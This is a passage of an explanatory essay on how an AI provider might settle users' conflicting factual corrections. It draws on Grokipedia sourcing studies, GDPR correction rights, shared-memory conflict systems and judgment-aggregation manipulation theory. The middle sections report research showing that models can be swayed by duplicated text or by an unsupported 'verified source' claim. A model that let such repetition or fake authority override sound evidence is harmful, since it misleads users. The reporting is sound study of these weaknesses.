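Wikipedia's editors also maintain public ratings of sources, so they don't have to argue about the same newspaper on every page. Grok chooses its own sources for Grokipedia. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports that 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, lead to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable or no longer accept. The difference between the two encyclopedias is larger on controversial topics, where 85.3% of Grokipedia's pages cite at least one generally unreliable source, against 53%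 of Wikipedia's. Musk built Grokipedia because he considers Wikipedia biased, so he would presumably reject its ratings as a standard, but anyone can at least read and dispute them.

Some errors don't depend on whose ratings we use. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist stated that her father had died in May 2021. The citation led to a 2017 ranking of Canadian rock songs, which didn't mention his death and came out while he was still alive. An arbiter that opened the link and checked the date would have caught this.

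Grok also intervened most on disputed subjects. Hadad and colleagues compared Wikipedia pages with their Grokipedia counterparts and found that Grok was more likely to have rewritten pages with more recent reverts, even after allowing for popularity and the number of references. An analysis of nearly 18,000 article pairs, announced by Trinity College Dublin, found that many Grokipedia articles were close to Wikipedia's versions but that a substantial subset differed markedly in sources and political leaning. Neither result shows which encyclopedia is more accurate. But readers most need to see how Grok made its choices when the subject is disputed.

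Wikipedia's method has drawbacks for a shared model. It depends on volunteers who are willing to argue about a bridge, and Adair describes them as overworked. He thinks they could learn from Grok's ability to find obscure details. A chatbot's users also have no talk page, so the seven people who sent corrections about the bridge have never seen one another's evidence. The provider would have to build a place for them to compare it.

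Decisions on one site can also affect other models. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis from March 2026 that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. A user who corrects ChatGPT may therefore be disputing something Grok decided.

### Which sources a model prefers

A model acting as arbiter will often have no independent knowledge of a small bridge, so it must choose between sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make this choice. The researchers invented people, buildings and organizations so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Each test contained two tables about the same invented subject that differed in one detail, such as a date. They asked each model which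 detail was right, first without naming any sources and then with a source for each table.

They measured the effect of the sources as

SP = P(A | sources) − P(A | no sources),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A. Suppose a model gives 1897 a probability of 50% when neither date has a source, and 70% when a government agency supports 1897 and a social media user supports 1903. Then SP is 20 percentage points in favour of the agency. The researchers averaged this over 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

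Every model ranked the four types of source consistently, and the rankings were similar across models. Overall, government agencies came first, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

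This may be a sensible starting point for a bridge's opening date, but Schuster and colleagues don't recommend it as a rule. Institutions can be wrong or captured by outside interests, and an individual may know more. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The engineer who replaced a bridge's deck probably knows more about it than the city's tourism office. An arbiter that ranks all individuals low would give that engineer's correction the same weight as another person's guess.

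Repetition could overturn the ranking. The researchers set one government source against social media in three ways:

- Two tables with the same content came from two different social media users. All the models now preferred social media, and SP moved by an average of 33.9 points.
- One social media user's table appeared twice. The models again preferred social media, with an average change of 30.0 points, although no new source had been added.
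- One table named both social media users as its sources. The models kept their preference for the government, and the change averaged only 6.2 points.

The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people who agreed. An arbiter with this weakness would bring back a crude form of counting, in which it might accept 1903 because one account had sent the same correction twice. Even a simple tally could avoid that by counting accounts. As the third arrangement suggests, the provider could merge identical requests into one entry with a list of senders before the arbiter reads them. Schuster and colleagues warn that real documents are harder to deduplicate than their tables. Users also seldom phrase a correction identically.

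Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Combining prompting with training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model and the only one they tried this on, to answer questions containing a repeated table the way the original model answered them without the repetition. In one comparison, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference between sources. All the experiments required the models to choose immediately between fixed answers, so a model that can reason at length or look up documents might do better.

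Most of the models rarely chose the option of saying that the question couldn't be settled. Seven of the 13 gave it an average probability below 3% when neither table had a source, even though they had no basis for choosing between the tables. An arbiter that has to abstain when the evidence is balanced would probably need an explicit rule to do so.

Users can also claim a source they don't have. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions, adding a note that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that were right without it. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), four models, including versions of Grok and GPT-4o, moved further towards clearly false claims that came with a more prestigious source, such as the World Health Organization. For claims worded in absolute terms,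 a prestigious source instead made the models more resistant.

The same tendency could favor a correction request that begins "according to the city archive." The arbiter needs to retrieve the archive's record, or at least treat an unsupported mention of the archive as the user's own claim.

Models may also give an answer between the conflicting values. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) proposes a measure for this, using workplace conversations in which four sources give conflicting numbers. If a is one source's figure, c is the average of the other sources that take a position, and ŷ is the model's estimate, then reliance on the first source is (ŷ − c)/(a − c). The value is 0 when the model follows the others and 1 when it follows that source. In the bridge example, if one source gives 1897, the others give 1903 and the model answers 1900, the value is 0.5. No source supports 1900 as the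 opening date, though a similar compromise might be fair for an estimate of next year's sales.

### The legal right to a correction

Most users have no legal claim on an arbiter that rejects their request. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes an exception for facts about a person, through three of its articles:

- Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organizations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.
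- Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay, and incomplete data completed.
- Article 18 lets people restrict the use of data while the organization checks a claim that it is inaccurate. During that time the organization may store the data but, with some exceptions, may not otherwise use it.

These rights don't treat users alike. Of the people who disagree about why Anna left her company, only Anna has a right to correction under Article 16. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest policy does nearly the opposite. It kept Adair from editing his own biography, on the assumption that people aren't neutral about themselves.

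Anna's right under the GDPR covers inaccurate data, and the company first decides whether the data is inaccurate. She can complain to a regulator if she disagrees. Article 18 assumes that the company can check accuracy. OpenAI's statement that it can't independently investigate disputed facts fits poorly with that assumption, at least when the applicant's documents don't settle the matter.

Restricting the use of a fact stored in a model's weights is also difficult. A database administrator can lock one record, but every answer the model gives uses the same weights. The provider can try to keep the fact out of answers, which may satisfy the person concerned without changing what the model learned.

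Two complaints by noyb test these duties. The group announced the first on April 29, 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that figure. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him, and according to the complaint, OpenAI said that it could neither prevent nor correct such errors. Deciding who was right about the date would have been easy, but OpenAI's reply concerned its ability to control the model's output.

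The complaint went to the Austrian regulator, which concluded in September 2024 that the case wasn't solely its responsibility. The Irish Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The case was still pending 19 months after filing, according to noyb's tracking page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

The second complaint concerns the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. noyb (2025) filed it with Norway's regulator on March 20, 2025, citing Article 5(1)(d). It asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model (train it further) to eliminate inaccurate results. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint involved a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search, which improves accuracy. Search may well give the man's neighbours a true answer, but it doesn't remove the false association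 from the model's weights, so the model could repeat it when it answers without searching.

Ireland's regulator has led this case too since at least June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing. Both complaints ended up there because OpenAI opened an Irish subsidiary in February 2024. As the Cross-Border Data Forum explains, this brought the company under a rule that gives one national regulator the lead in cases across the EU. The rule protects the company from contradictory orders in different countries, but one regulator's delay then holds up the decision for everyone.

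## Record the dispute and leave it open

If an arbiter has only a guidebook that gives 1897 and a newspaper that gives 1903, they may have no good reason to choose either date. The provider can then store both dates with their sources and include them in the model's answer to everyone who asks, along with a note that the matter is unsettled.

That answer is accurate whichever date is right. The bridge can't have opened in both years, but it can be true that a guidebook gives one year and a newspaper the other. So the model can report what all seven users claim without contradicting itself or asserting more than the evidence supports. In terms of List and Pettit's theorem, the provider no longer requires a complete result. The same is true with a high voting threshold, but then the rival claims aren't reported.

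Keeping both claims also makes mistakes easier to undo. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that records a client's budget as $30,000, changes it to $50,000, and learns a week later that the change was an error. If the new figure erased the old one, the assistant can't restore the $30,000 figure. The paper's system keeps each replaced value and links it to its replacement, so withdrawing the replacement restores the earlier value. In the paper's test, the system recovered from every such error, while a memory that overwrites old values recovered from none.

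### A score with a margin for doubt

The provider still needs a way to tell an open question from one that the evidence settles. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a program called the Conflict Resolution Tracer (CRT). It controls what software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks, can write to a memory they share. CRT itself uses no language model, so people can replay its decisions and check them. Each new claim goes through four steps:

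1. **Source check.** CRT rejects a claim if its signature is invalid or if the agent has tried to set its own authority. It then calculates an evidence score, C, by multiplying a fixed value for the type of evidence by the evidence's relevance. The value is 0.90 for a database record, 0.75 for a document, 0.30 for an agent's bare assertion and 0.10 for unsigned evidence. The agent's stated confidence has no effect.
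2. **Repeated flipping.** If agents keep switching an entry back and forth, CRT freezes it and turns the new claim away, so that nobody can win by repetition. Otherwise it locks the entry while it deals with the claim.
3. **Scoring.** If the new claim contradicts the stored one, CRT gives each a score, Ψ = (R + C + T)/3. Recency, R, starts at 1 and by default halves every 24 hours. Trust, T, is the share of the agent's earlier claims in the same field that turned out to be right. It starts at 0.5 and drifts back there when an agent is inactive. If the two scores differ by at least 0.05, the higher one wins. Otherwise CRT keeps both claims.
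4. **Saving.** CRT archives a losing claim instead of deleting it. If the conflict is unresolved, the stored claim stays active and the new one waits as a pending alternative.

Suppose an agent stored 1897 yesterday, based on a record in the city archive's database, and 80% of its earlier claims about bridges were right. An agent with no history now submits 1903, based on a newspaper article. Both pieces of evidence are fully relevant. The score for 1897 is (0.50 + 0.90 + 0.80)/3, or 0.733, and the score for 1903 is (1.00 + 0.75 + 0.50)/3, or 0.750. The gap is only 0.017, so CRT keeps both dates.

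The result depends heavily on how fast recency decays.

| Recency halves every | Age of the stored claim | Score for 1897 | Score for 1903 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 day | 0.733 | 0.750 | both kept |
| 24 hours | 2 days | 0.650 | 0.750 | 1903 wins |
| 100 years | 1 day | 0.900 | 0.750 | 1897 wins |

A one-day half-life may suit a parcel's location, but the archive's evidence about a nineteenth-century bridge doesn't get weaker in a day. Jlassi and colleagues used half-lives of 7 and 30 days in two of their tests. A provider would need a far longer half-life for permanent facts.

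CRT also handles each entry separately, so it could still produce the incoherent 110. Even when it records disputes, a system needs to check linked facts together.

### Fewer wrong overwrites, and fewer answers

Jlassi and colleagues compared CRT with "last write wins", the rule that the latest claim replaces the earlier one. They used three datasets: PHEME, with 1,950 cases based on real Twitter rumours; QACC, with 495 questions whose sources may disagree; and MSM, a synthetic test with 192 invented people. A wrong overwrite means the right answer was among the claims but the rule chose another.

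| Test | Rule | Cases decided | Accuracy in decided cases | Wrong overwrites in decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | Last write wins | 100% | 16.0% | not measurable |
| PHEME | CRT | 73.7% | 17.7% | not measurable |
| QACC | Last write wins | 89.5% | 38.4% | 12.2% |
| QACC | CRT | 20.6% | 42.2% | 3.9% |
| MSM | Last write wins | 96.6% | 58.8% | 23.3% |
| MSM | CRT | 57.7% | 69.2% | 12.7% |

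CRT made significantly fewer wrong overwrites on both tests that could measure them. Its gain in accuracy was statistically significant only on the synthetic test.

The QACC result is weaker than it looks. Jlassi and colleagues also ran a version of CRT that scored claims by trust alone. Every claim in QACC had the same trust score, so this version couldn't settle any conflicts. It still decided 85 cases, presumably because the claims in them agreed. The full version decided 102, so it seems to have settled only about 17 conflicts, and its four wrong overwrites must have been among them. Last write wins made 54 wrong overwrites in roughly 358 conflicts. Seventeen cases are too few to show which rule chooses better, but CRT clearly avoided most errors on QACC by leaving conflicts unresolved.

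Leaving disputes open means giving fewer right answers. On QACC, CRT gave 43, against 170 for last write wins. Jlassi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by assigning one penalty to a wrong overwrite and another to an undecided case. On their figures, CRT is the better rule for MSM if a wrong overwrite is more than about 2.6 times as bad as an undecided case, and for QACC if it is more than about 6.8 times as bad.

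The loss can be even larger. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) used 282 questions to test memories that preserve conflicts. A system that always chose one claim got 97.5% right and 2.5% wrong. Systems that abstained when the claims were close got 64.9% right and 2.1% wrong, so they gave up 92 right answers to avoid one wrong one. In many of these questions the latest fact was the right one, which favoured choosing it.

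Abstaining worked much better when systems could check claims afterward. In 50 artificial tasks that allowed every system to verify some claims, the cautious systems succeeded every time. The system that had already discarded the rival claims succeeded in 60% of the tasks and acted on a false belief in the rest. A provider that marks facts as disputed therefore needs someone to return to them and check them, work that can easily stop, as Grokipedia's backlog shows.

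### Letting a model settle the clear cases

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to settle conflicts and keeps a record of the losing claims. Every item in the memory is marked as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. A checker with fixed rules first looks for mechanical conflicts, such as two plans that need the same resource at the same time. The language model then handles conflicts the rules can't settle. If one claim is more credible, the model confirms it and keeps the other, marked as contested or superseded. If two reasonable plans conflict, it keeps both and requests a new plan.

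The researchers tested this on 75 questions from ConflictBank, a collection of contradictory evidence. They replaced the names of each question's three sources with neutral letters so that the names couldn't reveal which source was reliable. LatticeMind answered 97% correctly, compared with 63% for a single model that read all three sources, 61% for a majority vote among three agents, and 45% for a debate among those agents. On a subset of 50 questions, LatticeMind's accuracy fell from 96% to 84% without the checker and to 82% without the reconciler, though only the second drop was statistically significant.

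These are large gains, but the test used only one model. Every question also had a right answer, so the test doesn't show whether LatticeMind leaves a question open when it should. The reconciler rates evidence partly by how a source describes itself and whether it cites anything. That is risky when the text comes from a user, since models readily accept a note that mentions a "verified source". A superseded claim can also never regain its old status, so if evidence from the archive later proves it right, somebody has to enter it again.

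### Conflicts that vanish before the answer

A stored dispute helps only if both claims reach the model that writes the answer. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied where conflicts get lost. The study used 11 legal document reviews and created 73 conflicts by changing a recurring figure in some documents but not in others. Three models reviewed the documents and reported any problems. Either one agent worked alone, or a lead agent was allowed or required to send workers to read the documents. Each model did every review twice under each arrangement.

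| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Lead had both figures | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Lead may use workers | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Lead must use workers | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

When the lead had to rely on workers, the workers found both figures more often but passed on both in only 35.2% of those cases. A worker who sees only 1897 has no reason to think the date is disputed, and may leave it out of a summary.

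Even when the lead had both figures, it often failed to flag the conflict. It flagged 72.2% of the conflicts when a single worker had reported both figures, but 17.1% when the figures came from different workers. Some of this gap may exist because the single-worker cases were easier, since the groups depended on what the workers happened to read and report.

For a shared model, this suggests storing rival claims in one entry, so that a search for either date returns both. A summary written for the model should also keep them together. Yang and colleagues found that memory systems for a single user can lose conflicts too.

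### When the writers are people

These systems merge claims from software agents or documents. A developer usually knows how many agents there are and what each one does, and the agents have no stake in which claim is accepted. But users of a public chatbot can open new accounts, mean different things by the same words, or ask for corrections they know are false. Volkov and colleagues note that their system has no protection against spam.

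CRT would need different settings too. It gives its highest evidence value, 1.00, to input that the system can confirm came from a user. This makes sense when the agents work for that user, but if the public can write to the memory, anyone's unsupported claim gets a higher evidence value than a database record. If two new users disagree about the opening date, their evidence and trust scores are equal, so only recency separates their claims. With the default half-life, CRT keeps both claims if the second arrives within about five hours and 40 minutes of the first. After that, the later claim wins, which CRT was supposed to prevent.

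Trust scores wouldn't help much. CRT updates them only when someone outside the system establishes who was right, and more than half of Grokipedia's contributors sent a single suggestion. Under the rule against repeated flipping, two stubborn users could also freeze the entry and block a correction from a third who has the construction records.

CRT also gives inconsistent results when claims arrive simultaneously. When Jlassi and colleagues submitted claims one at a time, CRT gave the same result in every run. When they submitted the same claims at once, it matched that result in 30% of runs on one workload and in none on two others. CRT lost no claims, but the active claim varied between runs. The researchers say this needs fixing before several writers use the system.

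### Ranks and references on Wikidata

Wikidata, the free database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, has long kept rival values from human writers. An editor can enter several values for one fact, with references for each. Wikidata's help page *Help:Ranking* describes three ranks:

- Preferred is for the most current value or the one that best represents consensus.
- Normal is the default and implies no judgement about accuracy.
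- Deprecated is for values known to be wrong, including ones that people once believed.

Editors could enter 1897 and 1903 at normal rank, each with its source. They can also note who disputes a value. By default, a search returns the preferred value, or all the normal ones if none is preferred, so people would get both dates until the editors agreed on one. The rejected date would stay on record so later editors would know not to add it again. Values that were once true aren't errors, so editors record when they applied instead of deprecating them.

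Even with ranks, editors still have to decide which value to prefer. Wikidata's help page on ranking says that ranks express consensus, not an editor's own view, and that disagreements belong on the item's discussion page. The help page on single-value constraints also proposes this use of ranks for birthplaces, with editors keeping every sourced value and marking the most trustworthy as preferred for those who need only one.

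Wikidata editors seem to record few disputes. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* counted attributions of artworks that scholars had discarded. These made up 8.5% of the attributions in RKD, a Dutch art-history database, but only 0.13% of those for a large set of European paintings in Wikidata. The two collections contain different works, so some difference is possible, but a gap this wide suggests that many disputes are missing from Wikidata. Editors also used ranks inconsistently, deprecating some discarded attributions and leaving others at normal rank. One contributor complained on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' bug tracker, that most new users don't notice ranks and often delete values they should have deprecated.

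The dispute can also disappear when other software uses the data. Wikimedia offers a simplified format that contains only the best-ranked values, without ranks, notes or references. If the editors rank 1897 highest, a chatbot that reads this format gets only that date, with no sign that it is disputed.

### Settled facts and single answers

If any objection is enough to mark a fact as disputed, a single user can cast doubt on anything. A model that treated the Holocaust's death toll as an open question because some Grokipedia readers wanted it understated would mislead people, even though someone does dispute the figure. The provider therefore needs a minimum standard for objections.

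CRT's margin could supply a threshold for recording a dispute. If two claims have equal recency and trust, a bare assertion at 0.30 scores 0.2 less than a database record at 0.90, so it loses outright and no dispute appears. This works only if the provider gives a user's unsupported word the lower value. Wikidata requires a source for every claim, including deprecated ones, but a determined group can publish a website and cite it. Someone then has to judge the source, as an arbiter would, though this is easier because they only have to decide whether the objection deserves a mention. A provider that sets the threshold too high will hide real doubts.

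Leaving a dispute about a person open can itself be harmful. Describing the claim that the Norwegian man murdered his children as disputed would repeat the accusation. Wikidata has a related rule that editors can't keep private information about a living person, even marked as deprecated, if no public source contains it.

Other uses need one answer. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that programs that read two contradictory memories have "no principled way to choose between them". CRT avoids this by leaving the stored claim active, and Qin and Lu's system does the same but flags the claim as contested. This gives the program a single claim to use, but it favours whichever claim arrived first, and the order of arrival has little to do with which claim is true.

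The model can often give a definite answer without settling the dispute. If someone asks whether the bridge is more than a hundred years old, the answer is yes for both 1897 and 1903. But only 1897 is early enough for a heritage listing, so if the owner asks whether a repair needs heritage approval, somebody has to find out which date is right.

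## Whether users gain by requesting corrections they do not believe

So far the seven users have sent only what they believe. But an owner who needs heritage approval for a repair has a reason to want the model to call her bridge unlisted, whatever she believes about its age. Suppose the two users who believe 100 (the bridge is old, has lost its original span and has no listing) own the bridge together and care only about the listing.

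If the two users are honest, premise voting and the sum rule for merging both return 111, and the model's answer is that the bridge is listed. If both also deny p, they send 000, and only three of the seven users then accept p, while five still accept q. Premise voting gives not-p and q, so the listing rule gives not-r. The sum rule also returns 010, because that outcome now has the smallest total distance.

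| Outcome | Both owners honest | One denies p | Both deny p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 010 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 000 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The owners get the answer they wanted on the listing, but the model now dates the bridge to 1900 or later, which five of the seven users, including the owners, believe is wrong. One owner acting alone can't change a premise vote, since four users would still accept p. Under the sum rule, though, a single lie produces a tie between 111 and 010, which leaves the listing undecided.

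The two users who hold 010 could do the same by denying q. If all four do this, three users request 111 and four request 000, and both methods return 000. The model would then describe the bridge as newer, altered and unlisted, a combination no user believes.

### What counts as a gain

The owners gained nothing by another measure, the number of statements on which the model disagrees with them. They believe 100, which differs from both 111 and 010 on two statements. A user who only wanted the model to make as few mistakes as possible would have no reason to join them.

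*Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) notes that judgment aggregation has no standard definition of manipulation and proposes three. Unlike voters in an election, participants report what they believe rather than what they want, so the theorist has to guess their preferences from their reported beliefs.

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive to do so. A user has an opportunity to manipulate the outcome on a statement if it differs from her own judgment when she reports honestly, but would match her judgment if she misreported on that statement or another. She may not want to use that opportunity. In their example, the owner of an oil company believes that carbon emissions warm the planet, but doesn't want the group to reach that conclusion because it would raise the company's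 taxes.

They distinguish people who care only about the conclusion, like the bridge's owners, from people who care only about the premises. Premise voting is strategy-proof for those who care about the premises, because for them it is just a majority vote on each point that matters to them. It is not strategy-proof for those who care about the conclusion. Someone who wants r rejected never does worse by denying both p and q, and someone who wants r accepted never does worse by affirming both. If everybody votes this way, each premise gets exactly as many votes as the conclusion would have got.

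When people care only about the conclusion, premise voting and conclusion voting give the same verdict. For the bridge, that verdict is four to three against the listing. Premise voting's main attraction was that the model could give reasons for its answer, but those reasons are now based on false reports.

Most users who report a wrong date presumably want it corrected. Owners, business rivals and campaigners are more likely to care about one conclusion and treat other facts as a means to it. The theorems identify opportunities to lie, but not how many users would take them.

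### Merging operators and a summer holiday

Everaere and colleagues give a formal definition of manipulation for merging. Let K be what a user believes, K′ what she might send instead, and E the requests from everybody else. With i measuring how satisfied a user with beliefs K is by a result, she can manipulate if

i(K, Δ_μ(E ⊔ {K′})) > i(K, Δ_μ(E ⊔ {K})),

where ⊔ adds her base to the others. This assumes that she knows their requests and how the operator works. The researchers use three main measures of satisfaction:

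- Compatibility is 1 if the result leaves her beliefs possible, and 0 otherwise.
- Imposition is 1 if the result implies everything she believes, and 0 otherwise.
- Share is the fraction of the outcomes in the result that fit her beliefs.

A lie can succeed when three friends are planning a holiday. Marie would accept a long holiday with both seaside and mountains, a short one in the mountains, or staying at home. Alain wants a long seaside holiday or a short mountain one, and Pierre wants a long seaside holiday or none. The sum rule returns a three-way tie between staying at home, a short mountain holiday and a long seaside holiday. Marie dislikes the long seaside holiday.

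She can remove the long seaside holiday by hiding that she would accept the long holiday with both destinations. The two differ on only one point, so admitting that she would accept the holiday with both destinations lends support to the seaside one. If she says she would accept only the short mountain trip or staying at home, the seaside holiday drops out and her share rises from two thirds to one.

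Everaere and colleagues then work out when a single user can gain from such a lie.

| Operator | When nobody can gain by lying |
|---|---|
| Sum of Hamming distances | If the user's true base is complete. For compatibility and imposition, also if there are only two users and no constraint. |
| Ordered maximum | Only for imposition, with two users, no constraint and a complete true base |
| Number of users whose base the outcome fits | Always |
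| All maximal selections from the pile of statements | Always for compatibility and imposition, but not for share |
| Only the selections with the most statements | No guarantee, even with two users, no constraint and a complete true base |

The ordered maximum does badly because it keeps the furthest user as close to the result as possible, so a user can move the result towards her beliefs by requesting corrections further from it. Take the earlier case in which three users hold 100, two hold 010, and the operator returns the compromise 000. If one of the three sends 111 instead, 000 differs from her request on all three statements, so the operator returns a tie between 100, which she believes, and 010. But if two of the three send 111, the operator returns a tie between 111 and 010, neither of which they believe.

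Other researchers have found the same weakness in judgment aggregation. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) proves that rules designed to treat the worst-off participant well can't be strategy-proof. It also considers participants who get a better result by submitting nothing. A provider whose rule allowed this could give a user who had noticed a real error a reason not to report it.

### Why the owners don't contradict the theorem

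Both owners have complete bases, and according to the table, nobody with a complete base can gain by lying under the sum rule. That result applies to a single liar and measures her success against everything she believes. An owner who believes 100 scores zero for both 111 and 010 on all three measures, because neither outcome is 100. The owners gain only because they care about r alone, and neither can guarantee r without the other.

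Even the operator with "always" in its row fails against such people. It returns the permitted outcome that fits the most users' bases, so 111 wins with three users. If both owners send 010, then 010 wins with four.

Everaere and colleagues also test a fourth measure, based on how close the result comes to the user's own base. It takes the smallest number of statements on which the two differ, divides it by the total number of statements, and subtracts that fraction from 1. Under this measure, users can gain by misreporting their beliefs to the sum rule, the ordered maximum or the operator that counts fitting bases, even when there are only two users and both have complete bases. As in elections, a user can gain by giving up a losing first choice to support a second choice. Suppose three people send 111, two send 000, and a sixth believes 100. If the sixth person sends 100, 111 wins when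 fitting bases are counted. If she sends 000 instead, 000 ties with 111, and it differs from her view on one statement rather than two. The researchers think the other three measures suit beliefs better, since a result that is merely close to what someone believes still contradicts it. A user with several corrections at stake, however, might well settle for getting most of them.

The guarantee for complete bases is also less useful here than it looks, because most correction requests cover only one or two statements. Suppose an eighth user joins the original, honest seven, and she knows only that the bridge isn't listed. If she says just that, 111 has the lowest total, at 9, against 10 each for 100 and 010, so the model still calls the bridge listed. Her request adds only 1 to the total for 111, because her base fits the forbidden outcome 110, which differs from 111 in one statement. If she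 pretends to know that the bridge is also new and altered, 111, 100 and 010 tie at 11. The share of winning outcomes in which the bridge isn't listed then rises from zero to two thirds.

Applying the listing rule to her base before measuring distances would have given her the same three-way tie even if she had been honest. This favours that variant, at least in this case.

The eighth user lied by claiming to know more than she did. Everaere and colleagues prove that the opposite lie, claiming to know less, never helps a user under any distance-based operator when satisfaction is measured by compatibility, imposition or share. A provider can therefore let people leave questions blank without inviting this kind of manipulation. It has more reason to ask for evidence when a request answers every question.

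### The price of a rule that nobody can game

Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that, if users may send any complete and coherent base, a rule offers no opportunities for manipulation exactly when it satisfies monotonicity and the independence condition from the theorems about counting. Monotonicity means that extra support never causes the rule to drop a statement.

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) explains why independence and monotonicity are enough to keep users from gaining by lying. Under independence, a user's vote on the date has no effect on the listing, so she can consider each statement separately. Under monotonicity, the best she can do for each statement she believes is to support it. Without independence, a user can in some cases change the answer about one statement by changing what she says about another, as the owners did.

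Majority voting on each statement is independent (the result for a statement depends only on the votes on that statement) and monotonic (extra votes for a statement never cause it to be rejected), so users cannot manipulate it. However, the statements it accepts can contradict one another. Merging operators avoid these contradictions by giving up independence, which can let users gain by requesting corrections they do not believe.

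Dietrich and List consider agendas in which a chain of conditional entailments leads from every statement to every other. They show that, for such an agenda, only a dictatorship can always return a complete and coherent result, accept or reject any statement given suitable votes, and offer no opportunity for manipulation. Their example is a tenure committee whose case has the same form as the bridge example, except that the members also vote on the rule linking premises to conclusion. In the bridge example the listing rule is fixed, so one non-dictatorial rule also meets these conditions. It accepts each of p, q and r only if every user accepts it, and no user can manipulate it by misreporting.

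A newer theorem in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) rules out this exception by replacing the ban on dictators with two requirements. The rule must treat users alike, and it must be neutral when users are split between just two complete sets of answers, so that if the two groups swapped positions, the winner would change too. No coherent rule can meet these requirements and resist manipulation if the agenda has a minimal contradiction involving more than two issues, such as the bridge's {p, q, not-r}. The rule that needs everybody's agreement isn't neutral, because a single user at 000 beats six at 111, and 000 would still win if they swapped positions.

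The 2026 theorem also covers numbers, such as dates and lengths. A user can manipulate the result if she can move it towards the number she believes by reporting a different one. Averages are easy to manipulate in this way. If three users say that a bridge opened in 1897, two say 1903 and two say 1910, the average falls in 1902. One of the users who believe 1910 can raise it to 1909 by claiming 1960. The median stays at 1903 whether she says 1910, 1960 or 2500.

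When numbers are linked, taking the median of each can again produce inconsistent results. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each expert's GDP figure is the product of the other two. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of €2,900 billion, but the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. A provider could take medians for the first two and calculate GDP from them, but then someone who cares about GDP has a reason to misstate the number of workers.

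Botan and Endriss (2020), in *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation*, suggest a compromise in which a rule must resist manipulation only when majority voting would be coherent on either the honest requests or the ones the liar hopes to bring about. They show that the Kemeny rule, which corresponds to the sum rule here, meets this requirement. This helps somewhat, because a provider probably faces many corrections that involve no paradox, but it doesn't stop the owners, who work as a pair and care about one statement.

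In *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, Novaro and Endriss study manipulation by groups and find cases in which they can rule out manipulation by two people. They assume that group members want to disagree with the outcome on as few statements as possible, and by that standard the owners were indifferent.

### What a liar has to know and work out

The theorems usually assume that a liar knows what everyone else has sent, but chatbot users normally don't. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019), in *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, show that the impossibility results no longer hold when people know less. The plurality rule becomes strategy-proof if participants know nothing about one another's judgments, and premise voting does so if even a negligible amount of information is withheld.

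This suggests that a provider should keep pending requests private, which conflicts with the open logs that let outsiders check an arbiter's decisions. Even without those logs, anyone can infer some of what others have requested by asking the model about the bridge before and after sending a correction. Secrecy also doesn't stop people who care only about the conclusion under premise voting. An owner who wants r rejected can deny both premises without knowing anything about the other users, since this never makes her result worse.

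Perhaps users would find it too difficult to work out which false correction would benefit them. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* proves that deciding whether a user can manipulate premise voting is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP, while computing the honest result is quick. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (de Haan, 2016) places the manipulation problem for the Kemeny rule in a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. It is equally hard to plan how to bribe other participants, or which questions to add or remove, to get a preferred result.

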